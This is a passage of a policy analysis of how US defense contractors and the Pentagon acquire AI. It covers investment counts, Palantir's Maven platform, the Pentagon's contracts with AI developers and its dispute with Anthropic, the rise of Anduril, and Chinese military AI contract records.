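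CSIS gives some support to the risk explanation. Many defense contracts are "cost-plus", meaning the government pays the contractor's costs plus a fee, which protects the company when a project overruns. CSIS also cites consultant Martin Bollinger's 2022 study for the Pentagon, which found that defense stocks gave better returns for their risk from 2000 to 2019 than stocks in many faster-growing sectors. Shareholders who chose defense for its predictability may not want their company to invest in startups, although a large defense company could lose a $3 million stake without them noticing.

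### Could the Pentagon manage without the defense companies?

Temin suggested that low investment by defense companies "may not net out that big of a problem", because the Pentagon can buy from startups directly. If so, the reasons for the low investment may not matter much. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) opened in Silicon Valley in 2015 to find useful commercial technology, and at the time of the study the Pentagon also had a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Both could use "other transaction authority" to sign contracts quickly, outside many of the normal purchasing rules.

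Luong agreed that DIU was screening AI startups, but said the largest defense companies still handle integration and also know the Pentagon's bureaucracy and regulations. Temin conceded that the company that builds a tank is probably best placed to integrate AI into it.

Flagg and Corrigan's findings support Luong. As of March 2021, the Pentagon had 28 organizations for building ties with private innovators, and they had delivered dozens of tools without changing the major platforms. In 2020, DIU highlighted projects including small commercial drones and software that detects illness through wearable devices. Its 2021 budget was $66.9 million, less than 0.03 percent of the Pentagon's budget for buying and developing equipment. DIU could pay a startup for a prototype but couldn't promise orders large enough to sustain a business. Five companies received $630 billion in Pentagon contracts from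 2016 to 2020, about a third of the total.

This support isn't fully independent because Flagg also co-wrote the brief. The innovation offices publish few details about what they deliver, so the paper relies partly on inference.

Flagg and Corrigan's explanation is also a problem for the brief. They argue that the officials and companies behind big weapons programs care most about delivering on time, on budget and to an agreed specification. If that's right, Harrow could buy Pinpoint and still have no reason to put Pinpoint's software into a tank, because the Pentagon's specification doesn't require it. More investment by defense companies would then achieve little unless the Pentagon changed what it orders.

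Using Bollinger's data on who holds the main contracts for major weapons programs, CSIS found that companies with little or no commercial business accounted for 61 percent of the programs by value in 2024, up from 6 percent in 1989. Adding companies whose only commercial business is in aerospace, such as Boeing, brings the figure to 86 percent. Luong is therefore right that a new technology usually has to go through these companies to get into a major system. But most of them also have little contact with the commercial markets where AI is developing fastest.

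Some of that increase reflects changes of ownership. Ford sold its missile and satellite subsidiary to Loral in 1990, and Loral sold its defense business to Lockheed Martin in 1996. The same factories could have moved from the commercial category to the specialist one without changing what they made. The data also cover only prime contractors, so they leave out commercial companies that supply AI as subcontractors.

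### Partnerships with AI developers

A defense company can also license AI from its developer. The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, a command platform that the American military uses for tasks including choosing targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to apply commercial AI to battlefield intelligence. Google was the main partner until 2018, when it withdrew after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir, a data analytics company, took over Google's contract. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Palantir owns the platform, although public money paid for its development.

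The platform's tools include large language models from OpenAI and other developers. Palantir can offer these models without owning a stake in the developers, so a count of investments and acquisitions would not include this arrangement.

Maven also shows how quickly such an arrangement can change. It used models from Anthropic, which refused to loosen its restrictions on using them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Trump administration declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work, including all of Palantir's, to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven's users now have models from OpenAI and xAI.

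Michael had an interest in describing the change as a success. Toh and Mullins wrote in October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but the news reports they cite on the difficulty of removing Anthropic's models date from March. If Michael's account is roughly accurate, Palantir replaced an important supplier within months. That would have been much harder if Palantir had bought the supplier, which gives defense companies a reason to prefer licensing. Michael also said that the leading model changes every month, perhaps every week.

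### Direct contracts with AI developers

The Pentagon now buys from AI developers on a larger scale than when Temin raised the possibility. In July 2025 it chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work, Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Each contract was worth up to $200 million. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to combat, and that these prototypes became the basis for AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

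Besides the sale of software, all four contracts provide for the two sides to exchange information. Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, had to sue to get the documents, and many of the more than 400 pages were heavily redacted. Luong's point about who has the evidence therefore applies to direct purchases too.

Anthropic has since been excluded from military contracts, and a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion on September 25, 2026, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The decision also supports restrictions on defense contractors' use of Anthropic's models in Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was considering whether to seek further review of the ruling. In August, a judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation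 unlawful. The Pentagon has meanwhile made deals with other AI developers, and OpenAI now has a contract for classified networks.

The four original contracts could have paid up to $800 million in total, not far below the $1 billion in disclosed value that the brief found for the top 50 companies over eight years. That is still small compared with the Pentagon's total contracts, which the Quincy Institute's *Profits of War* puts at $2.4 trillion from 2020 to 2024, or about $480 billion a year.

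These purchases make Temin's objection stronger than it was in 2021. The military can get AI for analyzing intelligence or drafting documents without waiting for a tank builder to invest in a startup. Maven has also helped the military carry out strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Luong's reply still holds for AI that has to run inside a tank or an aircraft, because access to a language model doesn't provide that.

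Buying access also doesn't ensure that people can use the AI well. One American official told Vincent that Anthropic's Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, which didn't let users build agents or connect the AI to their email.

### New defense companies

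Some technology companies have become defense companies without any established contractor buying them. Palantir was 70th in the 2025 Defense News Top 100, which ranks companies by 2024 defense revenue. Anduril, an American maker of autonomous aircraft and submarines, joined the list at 93rd with an estimated $950 million in defense revenue.

Anduril is also a challenge to Luong's reply, because it builds whole systems. The Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics, not Lockheed Martin or Boeing, to make its first drones meant to fly alongside fighter jets. The Army gave Anduril $100 million to lead a team of technology companies building a prototype command system, the kind of integration work Luong expected large defense companies to do. Such contracts are still a small part of what the military buys, and nobody has shown that companies like Anduril could take over a submarine program.

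The latest companies with venture funding may not bring defense any closer to the commercial economy either. Gregory Allen, who co-wrote the CSIS study, told DefenseScoop that they are "aiming to be the next generation of defense market specialists" (*Data highlights US defense industry’s modern separation from the broader economy*).

Both companies are growing fast. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Guiberteau Ricard, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ranks Anduril 80th, with arms revenue up 115 percent to $2.0 billion, and Palantir 93rd, up 67 percent to $1.4 billion. Palantir's rank depends heavily on the list used, because estimates of its defense revenue differ. SIPRI's figures imply about $840 million in 2024, little more than half of the nearly $1.6 billion that Defense News gives for that year. Defense News may have included sales to civilian agencies.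 Washington Technology's *2026 Top 100* (2026), which counts only prime contracts with the American government, lists $709 million in defense revenue.

Neither Palantir nor Anduril would be in a top 50 yet, but Anduril may not be far off. On the 2025 Defense News list, the company in 28th place had $5.2 billion in defense revenue and Palantir, in 70th, had nearly $1.6 billion, so the threshold for the top 50 was between those figures. Anduril's president told Defense News that its revenue had roughly doubled every year for five years. One more doubling would bring it to about $4 billion.

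A repeat of the brief would then cover a different group of companies. Suppose Anduril and Palantir replaced two companies that had invested in AI startups, and made no AI deals themselves. The number of investing companies would fall from 11 to nine, even though the top 50 would have far more AI than before. If Anduril instead bought several small AI companies, the number of acquisitions would rise even if the older defense companies had not changed their behavior. A repeat could address this by counting deals for both the original 50 companies and the current 50.

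The new companies also complicate what counts as an AI deal. While Anduril is privately held, it would probably count as an AI company under CSET's definition, and a prime contractor's stake in it would count as an AI investment. Once Anduril was in the top 50, the same stake would be an investment by one large defense company in another. A stake in Palantir wouldn't count at all, because Palantir is publicly traded.

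### What contract records reveal

CSET's later study of Chinese military AI avoids some of these problems by looking at what the military bought. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to identify the contracts that involved AI. A search of company descriptions might miss a radar manufacturer that sells the military an AI system, but this method would include it.

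The notices list 1,560 winners. McFaul and colleagues focused on the 338 that won at least two contracts, counting subsidiaries' contracts as their parent companies'. Of these, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", companies that don't report being state-owned, and two-thirds of them started after 2010. The 243 nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions did.

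The established defense companies still won the larger contracts. A state-owned company's average contract was worth about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for a nontraditional vendor. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) won 90 AI contracts in the two years. A count like the brief's would not show that CETC was one of the military's main AI suppliers.

Contract notices also cover suppliers that nobody can invest in. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organization, and its affiliates won 92 of the contracts. The notices often describe the product, such as a speech translation system or a model for controlling swarms of underwater drones. Investment records rarely show whether a startup's technology reached a military.

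The Chinese data also have large gaps. They exclude classified contracts, so McFaul and colleagues don't treat them as representative of everything the military buys. Just over a quarter of the notices list no price. Many of the nontraditional vendors probably have unreported ties to the state.

Researchers also can't determine from award notices whether defense companies develop AI themselves or subcontract for it. If CETC wins a contract for a drone and pays a startup to write the vision software, the notice may name only CETC. Researchers would still need the company's own records.
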